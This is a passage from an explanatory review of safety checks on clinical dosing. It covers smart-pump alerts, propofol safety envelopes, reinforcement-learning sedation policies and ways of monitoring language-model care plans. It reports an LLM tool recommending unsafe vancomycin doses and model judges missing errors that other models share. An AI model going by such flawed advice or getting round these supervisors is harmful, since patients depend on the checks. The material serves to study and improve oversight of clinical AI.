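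*Benefits and Risks of Using Smart Pumps to Reduce Medication Error Rates* (Ohashi, Dalleur and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 21 studies of these pumps. The pumps stopped some potentially fatal mistakes, including a noradrenaline infusion at 100 times the intended dose and a heparin infusion at 13 times. In one before-and-after study, errors fell by 79% when nurses used the safety software and did not change significantly when they left it off.

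The evidence that patients came to less harm is much weaker. The only randomised trial in the review found no difference in injuries from drugs between the groups as assigned. After the researchers corrected for whether nurses had used the software, preventable injuries were lower with smart pumps, at 0.18 against 0.28 per 100 patient-days on a pump, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.27). The evidence had changed little twelve years later. *Benefits and risks of using smart infusion pumps for parenteral drug administration* (Sánchez Piedra, Roncal Redín and Martín Sánchez, 2026), an assessment for the Spanish health ministry, concluded that the pumps may reduce errors in dose and rate. Most of the studies it reviewed compared periods before and after installation and measured how staff used the pumps, so they provide little evidence about harm.

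The largest set of figures on warnings comes from *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by employees of the pump manufacturer Baxter. The study covers 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The pumps produced about 33 alerts per 100 infusions programmed through the drug library. Clinicians overrode 96.4% of the alerts that could be overridden.

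| Type of alert | Alerts per 100 infusions | Overridden | Share of all "good catches" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Not possible | 68.0% |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 18.9% |
| Large change in rate | 20.3 | 97.8% | 13.1% |

A "good catch" here is an alert followed by a settings change recorded in the pump's log. The study also counted every hard-limit alert as a good catch, even though a clinician who meets a hard limit can leave the drug library and run the pump without it. The results may therefore overstate the value of hard limits, which appear to provide most of the benefit with the fewest interruptions. Souza and colleagues also could not tell which of the original settings would have hurt anyone.

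Many of the overrides were probably reasonable. A nurse treating a sudden fall in blood pressure has to raise the noradrenaline rate quickly, and an alert about a large change gives her no new information. The pump cannot distinguish this from a less reassuring case that Ohashi and colleagues describe, in which nurses thought dopamine was working too slowly and set off alerts by raising the dose to speed up its effect.

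Some staff avoid the software altogether. In the randomised trial, nurses bypassed the library for 25% of infusions on average, but for 61% of insulin infusions and 68% of infusions of propofol, a sedative that can lower blood pressure dangerously. By contrast, Souza and colleagues found that only about 4% of infusions ran outside the library. In a simulated ward that Ohashi and colleagues describe, nurses corrected the dose after 75% of hard-limit alerts for a wrong dose. In the other cases, they got around the hard limit by using the pump's standard mode, which has no dose limits.

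Pumps also lack most of the information needed to tell whether a dose is wrong. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, the protocol for an English study, cites an earlier survey of one hospital's infusions that found 37 rate errors and 14 wrong drugs. The survey's researchers estimated that smart pumps working on their own would have prevented only one of the errors. If the doctor ordered 60 mL an hour and the nurse entered 80, for example, both rates may be well within the limits for that drug, and a pump that has not received the order cannot detect the difference.

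Connecting the pump to the electronic record addresses this directly. Borrelli, Lucaci and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Smart Infusion Pump Interoperability on Reducing Medication Administration*, found only three studies of such connections. They report that the errors a connection could affect fell by 15.4% and 54.8% in the two studies that counted them. Borrelli and colleagues include employees of Becton Dickinson, another pump manufacturer. The evidence is limited, but it is consistent with the enoxaparin case, where every limit that ignores the individual patient lets the order through.

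Hospitals can test limits before relying on them. For *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, researchers programmed pumps for two imaginary newborns, weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg, with rates that were correct, too high by a factor of 2, 5 or 10, or meant for another drug. They chose these mistakes from error reports in a neonatal ICU. A supervisor's developers could build a similar test from their own hospital's reports. Revising limits after launch also matters, and one hospital in Ohashi and colleagues' review reduced its alerts by 72% by repeatedly adjusting its library.

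Neither a soft nor a hard limit is obviously right for the kidney rule. If doctors override its warnings as often as nurses override pump alerts, a soft limit would stop few double doses. Doctors may take a warning about a specific patient's kidneys more seriously, though, since most pump alerts concern routine changes. A hard limit would stop the double doses but would also block a haematologist who has deliberately chosen a higher dose and is measuring the drug's effect with blood tests. Before choosing, a hospital could run the rule on past orders and see how many of the doses above the label had a documented reason.

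### A correct calculation and an unsafe dose

Vancomycin is an antibiotic that fails at low levels and can damage the kidneys at high ones, so pharmacists measure its level in the blood and adjust the dose. To help with this, researchers at Hospital Tengku Ampuan Rahimah in Malaysia built TDM-AID, which combines a reliable calculator based on fixed equations with a search of guidelines and the language model GPT-4o, which is now old. They ran it on the records of 30 adult patients, and two pharmacists compared its output with the advice the hospital's pharmacists had originally given.

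The calculation module was accurate in every case. The parts that relied on the language model had median scores of 83% for clinical judgement and 58% for predicting what would happen next, according to a summary on Apolitical, a website for public servants. In five of the 30 cases (17%), the system recommended a dose above a safety threshold that the researchers had set in advance. In all 30, it failed to properly recommend when to take the next blood sample.

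The language model had correct numbers but still proposed doses that the researchers considered too high, largely because the calculator supplied figures to the model but did not check how the model used them. A hard limit on the model's final dose would have stopped all five recommendations with little downside. Some may have been defensible, since a large patient with healthy kidneys can need an unusually high dose, but a pharmacist would then have reviewed them before anyone else acted on them.

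A simple program could detect the missing sampling times. If the recommendation had a required field for the date and time of the next sample, the program could reject it when the field was empty or the time had already passed. Judging whether the proposed time is a good one is harder, because it requires a model of how quickly the patient clears the drug.

Thirty old cases from one hospital are not enough to establish an error rate for other patients or newer models. The contrast between perfect arithmetic and flawed advice is more robust because both were observed in the same 30 patients.

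### Executable safety contracts

"Design by contract" is a systematic way for software engineers to specify the conditions a program depends on: what must be true of its inputs (preconditions) and outputs (postconditions), and what must stay true throughout (invariants). In *Designing Safety Specifications for Clinical AI*, Ahmed (2025) applied this method to models that predict how long a patient will stay in hospital, and wrote the contracts as code that runs alongside the model.

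The preconditions cover the integrity and timing of the data. For example, a prediction for 08:00 must not use a result that arrived at noon, an easy mistake to make when researchers train a model on completed records. The preconditions also cover patients whose full length of stay is unknown because the data end before they leave. The postconditions restrict the model to admissible predictions and cap the number of alerts it may issue. The invariants require its probabilities and ranges to be reliable, including within different groups of patients.

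Ahmed tested the contracts on two sets of hospital records, using fairly simple prediction models, and found problems that the usual accuracy measures had missed. In the data from several hospitals, the average error was acceptable, but the ranges predicted for patients' length of stay contained the true figure much less often than they should have. If a model claimed 90% confidence in ranges such as three to five days, for example, but they were right only about 60% of the time, a bed manager's plans would fail more often than expected. In another test, the probabilities were accurate but produced more alerts than the contract allowed. Adjusting the width of the ranges or the alert threshold often fixed such problems without making the predictions less accurate.

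No patient's care depended on these checks, and a prediction of length of stay is much simpler than a treatment plan. But the format suits the enoxaparin order well:

- **Precondition:** the creatinine belongs to this patient, has a known unit and is less than 24 hours old.
- **Postcondition:** the daily dose does not exceed the label's dose for the calculated clearance.
- **Invariant:** the share of enoxaparin orders that the rule stops each month stays near its usual level.

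Only the first two can stop her order, because the invariant concerns many patients at once. But the invariant can reveal a fault that no single order would. If a rule that normally stops three orders a week stops none for a month, the laboratory may have renamed its creatinine field, leaving the supervisor with old values.

### What the rules leave out

A rule covers only what someone thought to write down, and writing rules is slow. The most detailed drug check in *Supplementary Table 1* covers two drugs, digoxin and the anticoagulant warfarin. It would not have checked an order for enoxaparin, and checks for whole drug classes, such as opioids, had yet to be added as of March 2026. Within its scope, the check worked as intended. One invented patient had a dangerous combination of too much digoxin in the blood, low potassium, a slow pulse and disturbed vision. The language-model reviewer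 had led the system to mark the case for routine review, and the new rule raised it to the highest urgency. However, the developers validated their fixes in 81 runs on only four invented patients, including those whose cases had exposed the faults. The runs show that the repairs hold, but they can't tell us how many other faults remain.

Most omissions go undetected because a program can only look for steps that someone has listed. One ambitious rule in the register tries to catch an omission. It requires the agent's output to mention bleeding in the brain when a patient who takes an anticoagulant has had a fall and develops neurological symptoms. The rule exists because the language model had mentioned this possibility in some runs and left it out in others. It works for that combination, but a different drug, symptom or injury needs another rule, and there are soon too many combinations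 for any committee to cover.

Wrong diagnoses are even harder for these rules to catch. Suppose the woman's leg is swollen from an infection and she has no clot. An order for 50 mg of enoxaparin once a day would pass the kidney rule and every other check in the table, so she would receive an anticoagulant she does not need. A rule could require a scan confirming the clot before treatment continues, but it could not read the scan or judge whether the doctor was right to start treatment while waiting for it.

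Even a good rule needs maintenance, because manufacturers revise labels, laboratories change their units, and pharmacies switch to new concentrations. Programmers can also break a rule by accident. While reorganising their code, the register's developers removed a check for warfarin combined with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. Ward staff can't tell a deleted rule from a run of safe orders, because neither produces an alert.

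The standard protection is to keep a set of dangerous orders and run them through the supervisor after every change. The set should include at least two versions of the enoxaparin order. The supervisor should flag the dose when today's creatinine of 1.6 is on file, and return no verdict when only the old 0.8 is available.

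## Predicting whether a dose will keep the patient within safe limits

A written rule can check an enoxaparin order because the right dose changes little from day to day. The anaesthetic propofol is harder to check because the safe rate depends on how much the patient has received in the last few minutes. A typical pump limit is 600 mL per hour, or 100 mg a minute at the usual strength. A 70 kg adult may need that rate for a minute or two to fall asleep, but ten minutes at that rate would deliver a gram, about seven times a usual starting dose. A fixed limit low enough to prevent this overdose would also rule out the rate needed to put the patient to sleep.

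A supervisor can instead estimate how much drug is in the body and predict the effect of a proposed infusion rate. Engineers have worked out this kind of check in detail for propofol, mostly in simulation. Trials in patients have tested automatic pump controllers but provide little evidence about the check itself.

### From pump rate to effect

Most propofol models divide the body into three compartments: the blood, tissues that absorb the drug quickly, and tissues that absorb it slowly. With only the blood compartment, the concentration there, *C*p, follows a simple equation:

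d*C*p/d*t* = *u*/*V* − *k* × *C*p

Here *u* is the infusion rate, *V* is the volume the drug spreads through, and *k* is the fraction of the drug that the body eliminates per minute.

Propofol acts on the brain, where the effect lags behind the blood concentration. Models represent the lag with an effect-site concentration, *C*e, which moves towards *C*p at a speed set by the constant *k*e0:

d*C*e/d*t* = *k*e0 × (*C*p − *C*e)

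The Hill curve then converts *C*e into an effect between 0 and 1:

*E* = *C*e^γ / (EC₅₀^γ + *C*e^γ)

EC₅₀ is the concentration that produces half the maximum effect, and γ sets how steep the curve is. If EC₅₀ is 4 µg/mL and γ is 3, the effect is 11% of the maximum at a *C*e of 2 µg/mL and 63% at 4.8 µg/mL.

Propofol has different concentration-response curves for unconsciousness and low blood pressure. *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of 12 patients aged 70 to 85 in which the EC₅₀ was about 2 µg/mL for the fall in blood pressure but more than 7 µg/mL for depth of unconsciousness. Those patients received propofol alone, and adding an opioid greatly reduces the propofol needed for sleep. Even so, a dose that puts an older patient to sleep may lower their blood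 pressure too far.

### The safety envelope

Suppose that a patient's *C*p is 8 µg/mL, *C*e is 2, *k* is 0.1 per minute and *k*e0 is 0.25 per minute. The anaesthetist wants *C*e to stay at or below 4. These numbers are illustrative. If the pump stops now, the equations give:

*C*p(*t*) = 8e^(−0.1*t*)

*C*e(*t*) = 13.33e^(−0.1*t*) − 11.33e^(−0.25*t*)

*C*e keeps rising as long as it is below *C*p. It passes 4 after about 2 minutes, peaks at about 4.8 after 5 minutes, and falls back to 4 after about 10 minutes. No pump setting can now keep this patient within the limit, but a check on the current value would still pass because *C*e is 2, half the limit.

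The safety envelope is the set of states from which some permitted treatment still keeps the patient within the limits. Control engineers call it the viability kernel. If *K* is the set of acceptable states and *U* is the set of rates the pump can deliver, the envelope over a period *T* is:

*V* = {*x*₀ in *K* : some choice of rates in *U* keeps *x*(*t*) in *K* for all *t* from 0 to *T*}

The state *x* here is the pair (*C*p, *C*e). The recovery region in the simplex architecture is an envelope of this kind, calculated for a particular backup controller.

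When *C*e has only an upper limit, stopping the pump is always the safest action. A state is therefore inside the envelope if stopping now would keep *C*e at or below 4. The table gives this patient's boundary, rounded down.

| *C*e now (µg/mL) | Highest *C*p inside the envelope (µg/mL) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 4.0 |

To check a proposed rate, the supervisor calculates what *C*p and *C*e would be at the next check. Suppose *C*p is 6 and *C*e is 2, just inside the envelope, and an agent proposes a rate that would raise *C*p to 7.3 within a minute. *C*e would then be 3.0, and the highest safe *C*p at that level is about 5.7. Even if the pump then stopped, *C*e would climb to 4.8, so the supervisor should refuse the rate. It should also refuse a rate that holds *C*p at 6 for the minute, because *C*e would later peak at about 4.1.

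A real system also needs a lower limit, because a patient who receives too little propofol may wake during surgery. Stopping the pump is then not always safe, so a program has to search for rates that satisfy both limits. If no rate satisfies both, the anaesthetist has to relax a limit or use another drug.

Gaps between measurements also make prediction harder. In *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension*, a trial of automated fluid infusion during surgery, a cuff measured blood pressure every 2.5 minutes. In the first example, *C*e crosses its limit in less than 2.5 minutes.

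*Offline and Online Energy-Efficient Monitoring of Scattered Uncertain Logs* (Ghosh and André, 2024) describes a monitor that handles such gaps by calculating every state the patient could have reached since the last reading. The monitor raises an alarm if any of those states is unsafe. It can also schedule the next reading for the earliest moment at which a violation is possible. With this scheduling, it needed 84 readings to confirm that a simulated patient had stayed within the limits during a propofol infusion of 2,000 time steps. With readings at random times, it raised a false alarm at the 35th reading. The simulated patient was unusually predictable, because the only uncertainty in the model was up to 0.8 kg of body weight. With realistic differences between patients, the range of possible states would grow faster, and the monitor would need more readings or raise more false alarms.

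### Ten patient models and one safe rate

The envelope in the table applies to a patient whose constants are known. Before surgery, nobody knows exactly how strongly a patient's blood pressure will respond to propofol, and published models can be far off. Yousefi and colleagues found that one such model, extended to a 60-year-old, predicts a normal systolic pressure of 223 mmHg.

The group, based mainly at the University of British Columbia, therefore designed a safety system that has to work for several possible patients at once. They used models of how blood pressure responded in ten at-risk patients, who had needed continuous measurement through a line in an artery. Each model has its own envelope, and the system keeps the patient inside the region that all the envelopes share:

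*V*shared = *V*₁ ∩ *V*₂ ∩ … ∩ *V*₁₀

Overlapping safe envelopes might not be enough if one patient needed a higher infusion rate and another a lower one. Yousefi and colleagues prove that a single control action is safe for every model in the set, provided that propofol affects every model in the same direction, even if the strength differs. As in the simplex architecture, this safe action replaces the ordinary controller's output at the edge of the shared envelope.

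The team simulated nine of the patients, for whom they also had models of depth of anaesthesia, and limited the fall in blood pressure to 50%. The system kept every patient within the limit, but one very sensitive model can restrict the infusion for everybody, and most patients did not receive enough propofol to complete induction, the initial phase in which the patient loses consciousness.

To solve this, the system compares each model's prediction with the measured pressure, both expressed as percentages of the patient's starting value, and removes any model that misses by more than 17 percentage points. For example, it removes a model that predicts a fall of 45% when the actual fall is 20%, a gap of 25 points. In recordings from real patients, the first few minutes of data were enough to rule out the outlying models. With this step added, all nine simulated patients completed induction.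 If a sensor fails, the system removes no models and stays as cautious as before.

The guarantee is that blood pressure and the predicted drug concentrations stay within their limits, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The patient's true blood pressure response is one of those in the set.
- The model of how the body distributes and eliminates propofol is correct for this patient.
- The measurement error never exceeds the 17% threshold, and other software has already removed outlying readings.

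Yousefi and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and acknowledge that the first assumption may be unrealistic. A new patient may respond differently from all ten. The threshold has a similar weakness because it is the largest error they found when comparing the models with data from the same ten patients.

The pressure limit is also very loose. It allows a 50% fall, which would take a patient with a mean pressure of 90 mmHg down to 45, far below the 65 that clinicians often treat as the lowest acceptable value. When the team tried limits of 30% and 40%, some patients could not complete induction even though the system had an exact model of each one. An anaesthetist would usually give a drug to raise the pressure, but this system controls only propofol.

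### Moving the target instead of blocking the rate

A reference governor changes the target the controller aims for and leaves the pump commands to the controller. *Constrained Control of Depth of Hypnosis During Induction Phase* (Hosseinzadeh, Dumont and Garone, 2018) uses one to prevent propofol overdoses. Its scale for depth of hypnosis runs from 0 (awake) to 1 (maximum effect), with a target of 0.5 and a limit of 0.6. A controller that aims straight for 0.5 infuses propofol quickly and overshoots, so the governor starts with a lower target and raises it in stages.

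At each step, the governor predicts the patient's depth over the next 300 seconds as if the current target stayed fixed. It then finds the smallest remaining margin:

margin = minimum of (0.6 − predicted depth − allowance for error)

The target moves faster towards 0.5 when the margin is large and stops when the margin reaches zero. Each prediction took about 5 milliseconds on an ordinary computer, so the method would be fast enough for the operating room.

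Hosseinzadeh and colleagues compared the governor with two simpler approaches on models of 44 patients. They counted an overdose whenever depth exceeded 0.6.

| Method | Patients overdosed | Mean rise time | Mean settling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim directly for 0.5 | 44 of 44 | 1.7 min | 8.5 min |
| Raise the target on a fixed schedule | 5 of 44 | 5.1 min | 6.2 min |
| Reference governor | 0 of 44 | 4.6 min | 8.1 min |

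The result of zero violations is weaker evidence than it appears, because the team chose the allowance for error by simulating the same 44 patients a thousand times each, then made it 5% larger. When they added heavy noise to the measurements, depth exceeded the limit in some patients.

They also tried the governor on three patients from outside the original group, taken from the nine in the British Columbia simulations, and none had an overdose. The other six were over 60, outside the age range of the governor's models. Older patients are more prone to low blood pressure under propofol, so a hospital would particularly want protection for them. The governor does not limit blood pressure, although Hosseinzadeh and colleagues planned to add this.

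### Trials of automatic control in patients

A closed-loop system measures a physiological variable and adjusts treatment automatically. Khodaei, Candelino and colleagues (2019) write in *Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems* that such devices are not meant to replace clinicians, who choose the target and can supervise the treatment. There is much more clinical evidence for these controllers than for language-model agents.

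The largest body of evidence on depth of anaesthesia is a 2026 meta-analysis of 17 trials with 1,898 patients, which Eichhorn (2026) summarises for the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation. The trials used the bispectral index (BIS), a score from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from the brain's electrical activity. Automatic control increased the time patients spent within 10 points of the target by 17.6%. It also reduced time below 40, where anaesthesia is deeper than usual, without increasing time above 60, where the patient may be too lightly anaesthetised. Patients came off the breathing tube sooner, but the use of drugs to support blood pressure did not differ.

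There is less evidence for blood pressure. Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, found six randomised trials with 215 patients. In the five that measured blood pressure control, automatic adjustment of noradrenaline raised the share of time within the target range by 34 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20 to 47). It cut the share of time with low pressure by 18 percentage points.

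These improvements are large, but it is still unclear whether they reduce harm to patients. The pooled risk ratio for major adverse events was 0.73, with an interval from 0.15 to 3.44, so the data fit anything from a large reduction in risk to a threefold increase. Most of the trials took place during surgery or in the first hours after it, and several lasted only two to four hours.

Other trials have automated several drugs together. In *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, a computer controlled a sedative, an opioid and a muscle relaxant. All three effects were adequate 87% of the time under automatic control and 65% of the time under manual control. The developers had recently added a safety mechanism, but the trial compared the complete system with anaesthetists, so it cannot show whether that mechanism prevented any injuries.

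The trials are also too small to rule out rare failures. If about half of the 1,898 patients in the anaesthesia meta-analysis had automatic control and none suffered a serious failure, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of about 3 serious failures per 1,000 patients. Staff were there to take over, so the results apply to a controller with human backup.

### Dosing policies learned from past patients

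The controllers in most of these trials follow equations or rules that engineers wrote. Reinforcement learning instead produces a dosing policy from data. The program receives a numerical reward for good outcomes and searches for the doses that bring the highest reward. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection*, the method has controlled propofol dosing in healthy volunteers. Most research on ICU patients, however, uses old records.

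The choice of reward can make such a policy dangerous. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, trained two policies on data from 47,144 ICU stays in MIMIC-IV. Each policy suggests hourly doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine, another sedative. The first policy earns its reward only for low pain scores. The second also incurs a penalty if the patient dies by 30 days after discharge:

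reward = −*w* × average pain − 10*w* × death

Average pain ranges from 0 to 1, and death is scored as 1 if it occurs and 0 otherwise. A death therefore counts ten times as much as the worst possible pain throughout the stay.

On held-out records, patients whose clinicians had dosed more like the pain-only policy were slightly more likely to die (correlation 0.119). Closer agreement with the policy penalised for patient deaths was associated with fewer deaths (correlation −0.316). Sicker patients receive different doses and die more often, so these correlations do not show what would happen if a hospital followed either policy. They do suggest that a policy can do well on its goal and still favour doses associated with worse survival.

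The penalty for a patient's death is also much weaker than a safety limit, because it discourages dangerous doses on average but forbids none. Training also rewards the policy for staying close to what clinicians did. This makes extreme suggestions less likely but doesn't rule them out, so a supervisor would still have to check each dose.

Some projects add such a check. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, reports that several sedation systems have rules that can veto the learned policy, partly to stop drugs from building up in the body. ZW-AA-001, a Chinese system for general anaesthesia, combines neural networks that adjust infusion rates with rules that manage safety thresholds. *Clinical Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Decision Support System for General Anesthesia Management* (2026), co-written by employees of the manufacturer, compared the system's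 recommendations with what anaesthetists had done for 1,008 patients at six centres.

Agreement between the system and the anaesthetists was 91.1% on adjusting propofol but only 68.6% on whether to raise or lower it. For three of the four drugs that correct blood pressure or heart rate, agreement was between 17.4% and 29.8%, and the system recommended intervening more often than the anaesthetists intervened. No experts reviewed the disagreements, so it is not known which decisions were right. Because the system ran only on past data, the study could not show whether the system's rules would have kept patients within the thresholds.

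### Where the predictions stop working

Every envelope starts from an estimate of how much drug is already in the body. Yousefi and colleagues point out that clinical practice currently has no measurement of propofol concentrations that a safety system could use. The supervisor has to calculate them from the pump's history. If an anaesthetist injects 50 mg by hand and nobody records it, the estimate will be too low and the supervisor may approve an infusion rate that it should refuse.

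Surgical events can mislead the British Columbia system in a more dangerous way. Placing a breathing tube or making an incision often raises blood pressure. Suppose propofol alone would lower a sensitive patient's pressure by 45%, but the breathing tube pushes it back up, so the measured fall is only 20%. The system would remove the correct model because its prediction was 25 percentage points off. The remaining models would describe less sensitive patients, so the system would allow more propofol. Once the tube's effect faded, the pressure could fall well past the limit. The mathematical guarantee would not apply, because the error would have exceeded the assumed maximum of 17%.

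Bleeding has the opposite effect on the readings. None of the models includes blood loss, so as pressure falls, the system first removes the models of less sensitive patients and becomes more cautious. With enough bleeding, it could remove every model, leaving no envelope. It should then alert the anaesthetist and report that it can no longer check the infusion. Reducing the propofol might help a little, but the patient needs blood and a surgeon to find the source of the bleeding.

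The calculation is harder when the patient receives several interacting drugs. The ten British Columbia models describe patients who were also receiving the opioid remifentanil. If the anaesthetist changes the opioid dose, the same amount of propofol may have a different effect. A model could include both drugs, but each one adds more concentrations to track, and the work of calculating an envelope grows steeply with the number of concentrations. The measurements may not separate the drugs' effects either. Schiavo, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Performance of a Bispectral Index Controlled Closed-Loop Administration System*, tested a system that adjusts propofol and remifentanil together using the BIS. A rise in the BIS alone does not show whether the patient needs more sedative or more pain relief.

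Most care plans cannot be checked with an envelope, because an envelope needs a measurable state, a set of possible treatments, and equations that predict how each treatment changes the state. For enoxaparin, a pharmacologist could model the drug's level in the blood, but no equation predicts whether or when a particular patient will bleed. For a plan such as "treat as sepsis, consider dialysis and review tomorrow", nobody has a usable model of the patient, so the supervisor has to rely on other checks.

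## Using a second model to find unsupported recommendations

In another invented case, a woman's blood pressure falls two hours after bowel surgery. An AI agent reads her record, concludes that she has sepsis, and recommends antibiotics, fluids and noradrenaline. Every dose is within its limits, so a rule check passes the plan. No equation can determine whether she has an infection or is bleeding into her abdomen. If she is bleeding, the plan may raise her blood pressure for a while and delay the operation she needs.

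The table lists four methods that developers have proposed for checking this part of a care plan with language models. The published tests of these methods mostly use exam-style questions and written cases, and none took place in an operating room or ICU.

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | One question, put to the agent several times | Group the answers by meaning and measure the spread | Uncertainty score | An error the agent makes every time |
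| Claim checking | The agent's statements, the record and approved sources | Look for support for each statement | List of unsupported statements | Omissions; true statements that lead to the wrong conclusion |
| Model judge | The plan and written criteria, often with other models' opinions | Score the plan against the criteria | Score or grade, with reasons | Anything the other models also overlooked |
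| Tiers of agents | The whole case | Start with general reviewers and pass difficult cases to specialists | Risk level and recommendation | A dangerous case that the first tier does not pass on |

### Asking the same question ten times

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a model that sometimes names the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a different mutation of the same gene. Their measure, semantic entropy, reflects how much the answers vary in meaning rather than wording.

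A program puts the question to the agent ten times. A language model then sorts the answers into groups, placing two answers together only if each implies the other. "Internal bleeding" and "haemorrhage into the abdomen" might share a group, while "septic shock" would go in another. In the simplest version, *p*ⱼ is the share of answers in group *j*, and the entropy is:

*H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ

If six answers about the woman are sepsis, three are bleeding and one is a heart attack, *H* is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten were the same and 2.30 if all ten differed. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) applies the method to diagnosis and sends any case with *H* above a set threshold for further review.

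Researchers usually evaluate such a score by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A random score would give 0.5 and a perfect one 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.691 for a version that counts different wordings as different answers. Their models are now old, but *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports a similar value, 0.84, on biomedical questions.

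Results on clinical questions are mixed. *Calibrated?* (2026) describes semantic entropy as the most consistently calibrated method for them, meaning that its confidence matches how often the model is right. *Mind the Gap* (2025) also found good calibration for GPT-4.1 and two smaller OpenAI models, but the scores separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. Both can be true, because a model that is right 94% of the time and 94% confident in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a supervisor find the 6% that are wrong.

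A care plan also contains many statements, which may vary independently. Farquhar and colleagues handled this in short biographies by splitting each one into single claims, writing questions that each claim would answer, and asking the model those questions. For the woman's plan, one question might be "What is causing the low blood pressure?" and another "How much fluid should she receive?"

The grouping can go wrong too. In one of their examples, the program treated a full date and the year alone as different answers and raised a false alarm. The opposite mistake could be worse in an ICU. For instance, the program might group two answers because both say to start noradrenaline, even though their rates differ tenfold.

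### Errors that repeat every time

Repeated sampling detects an error only if the answer changes between samples. An agent that still recommends starch solutions for sepsis may do so ten times out of ten. Its entropy would then be 0, the same as for a correct answer that never varies. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this gap. Whenever a model answered a question incorrectly, they asked it the same question 15 more times. They called the error self-consistent if every answer meant the same as the first. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which is near chance or worse. The definition makes this almost inevitable, since an error that never varies has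 the lowest possible entropy.

More worryingly, as models grew, errors that varied from sample to sample became much less common, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Tan and colleagues tested now-superseded models on trivia and science questions, so their results don't show how often clinical agents make such errors. If the trend holds in medicine, though, repeated sampling will find a smaller share of the remaining errors as models grow.

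### Checking each claim against a source

A claim checker compares what the agent states with evidence from outside the model. Pylarinou, Gortzis and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring*, set out the steps in a design for agents that follow heart and lung surgery patients from consent to rehabilitation:

1. The retrieval program attaches a tag to every guideline recommendation, drug dose, complication rate and risk threshold that an agent uses, linking it to a document and section.
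2. A checker looks for claims without a tag. These came from the model's memory, so they go to a clinician.
3. Another program compares numbers with a reference table and cited recommendations with the stored guidelines. It also checks proposed drugs against the patient's current ones.
4. If anything disagrees, the agent must refer the decision to a clinician, however confident it is.

Nobody has yet run this design, so it has no measured performance. The closest figure comes from a different technique, in which the model has to write its answer from retrieved documents. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites a radiology system in which this technique reduced invented advice on contrast doses from 8% to 0%. According to the paper, outdated or imprecise documents can make the answers worse.

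A model can also check its own draft before giving a final answer. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes one such technique, chain-of-verification. It may catch one-off mistakes, but a model that has learned an outdated guideline is likely to miss the error when it checks its draft.

Claim checking can miss omissions, as the woman's sepsis plan shows. The agent may correctly state that she has a fever and a raised white cell count, and cite a current guideline on early antibiotics. The checker would confirm all three claims. But fever and a raised white cell count are common after surgery, and the plan does not mention that her haemoglobin has fallen from 11 to 8 g/dL, which suggests bleeding. Clegg and colleagues say that the only way to find an omission so far is to compare the source material with the output by hand.

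### Asking a second model to judge

A model judge scores a plan against written criteria. Clegg and colleagues built a small example for anaesthetic risk assessment to find out what evidence would justify relying on such a judge.

Their main example of a dangerous oversight is missing a patient's past treatment with bleomycin, which may be mentioned only in an old oncology letter. Bleomycin is a cancer drug that can leave the lungs sensitive to oxygen indefinitely. Anaesthetists routinely give patients much higher concentrations of oxygen than room air contains, and in someone who has had bleomycin, even years earlier, this can cause severe lung scarring. Mortality in the reported cases is high.

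In the York system, one agent proposes an operation and another, in the role of anaesthetist, writes a summary of the risks. Specialist agents for areas such as the heart, lungs and kidneys write their own summaries. The judge compares the anaesthetist agent's summary with each specialist's and awards up to 100 points:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Covers the risks the specialist found | 30 |
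| Includes the critical items on a fixed list | 30 |
| Is correct and specific | 20 |
| Puts the risks in the right order | 10 |
| Recommends matching actions | 10 |

Suppose the list of critical items includes bleomycin, and the lung specialist finds ten risks. The anaesthetist agent misses bleomycin but otherwise agrees, so it gets 27 points for coverage. One major miss limits the score for critical items to 12 points, which is 40% of the maximum. The other criteria earn all 40 of their points. The total is 79, a "medium" grade that a busy anaesthetist might accept. To prevent this, a separate rule caps the total at 69 after a major miss and sends the case to a person.

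If the lung specialist also misses bleomycin, the two summaries agree and the score could be 100. Clegg and colleagues acknowledge that the system would not detect an error both agents make.

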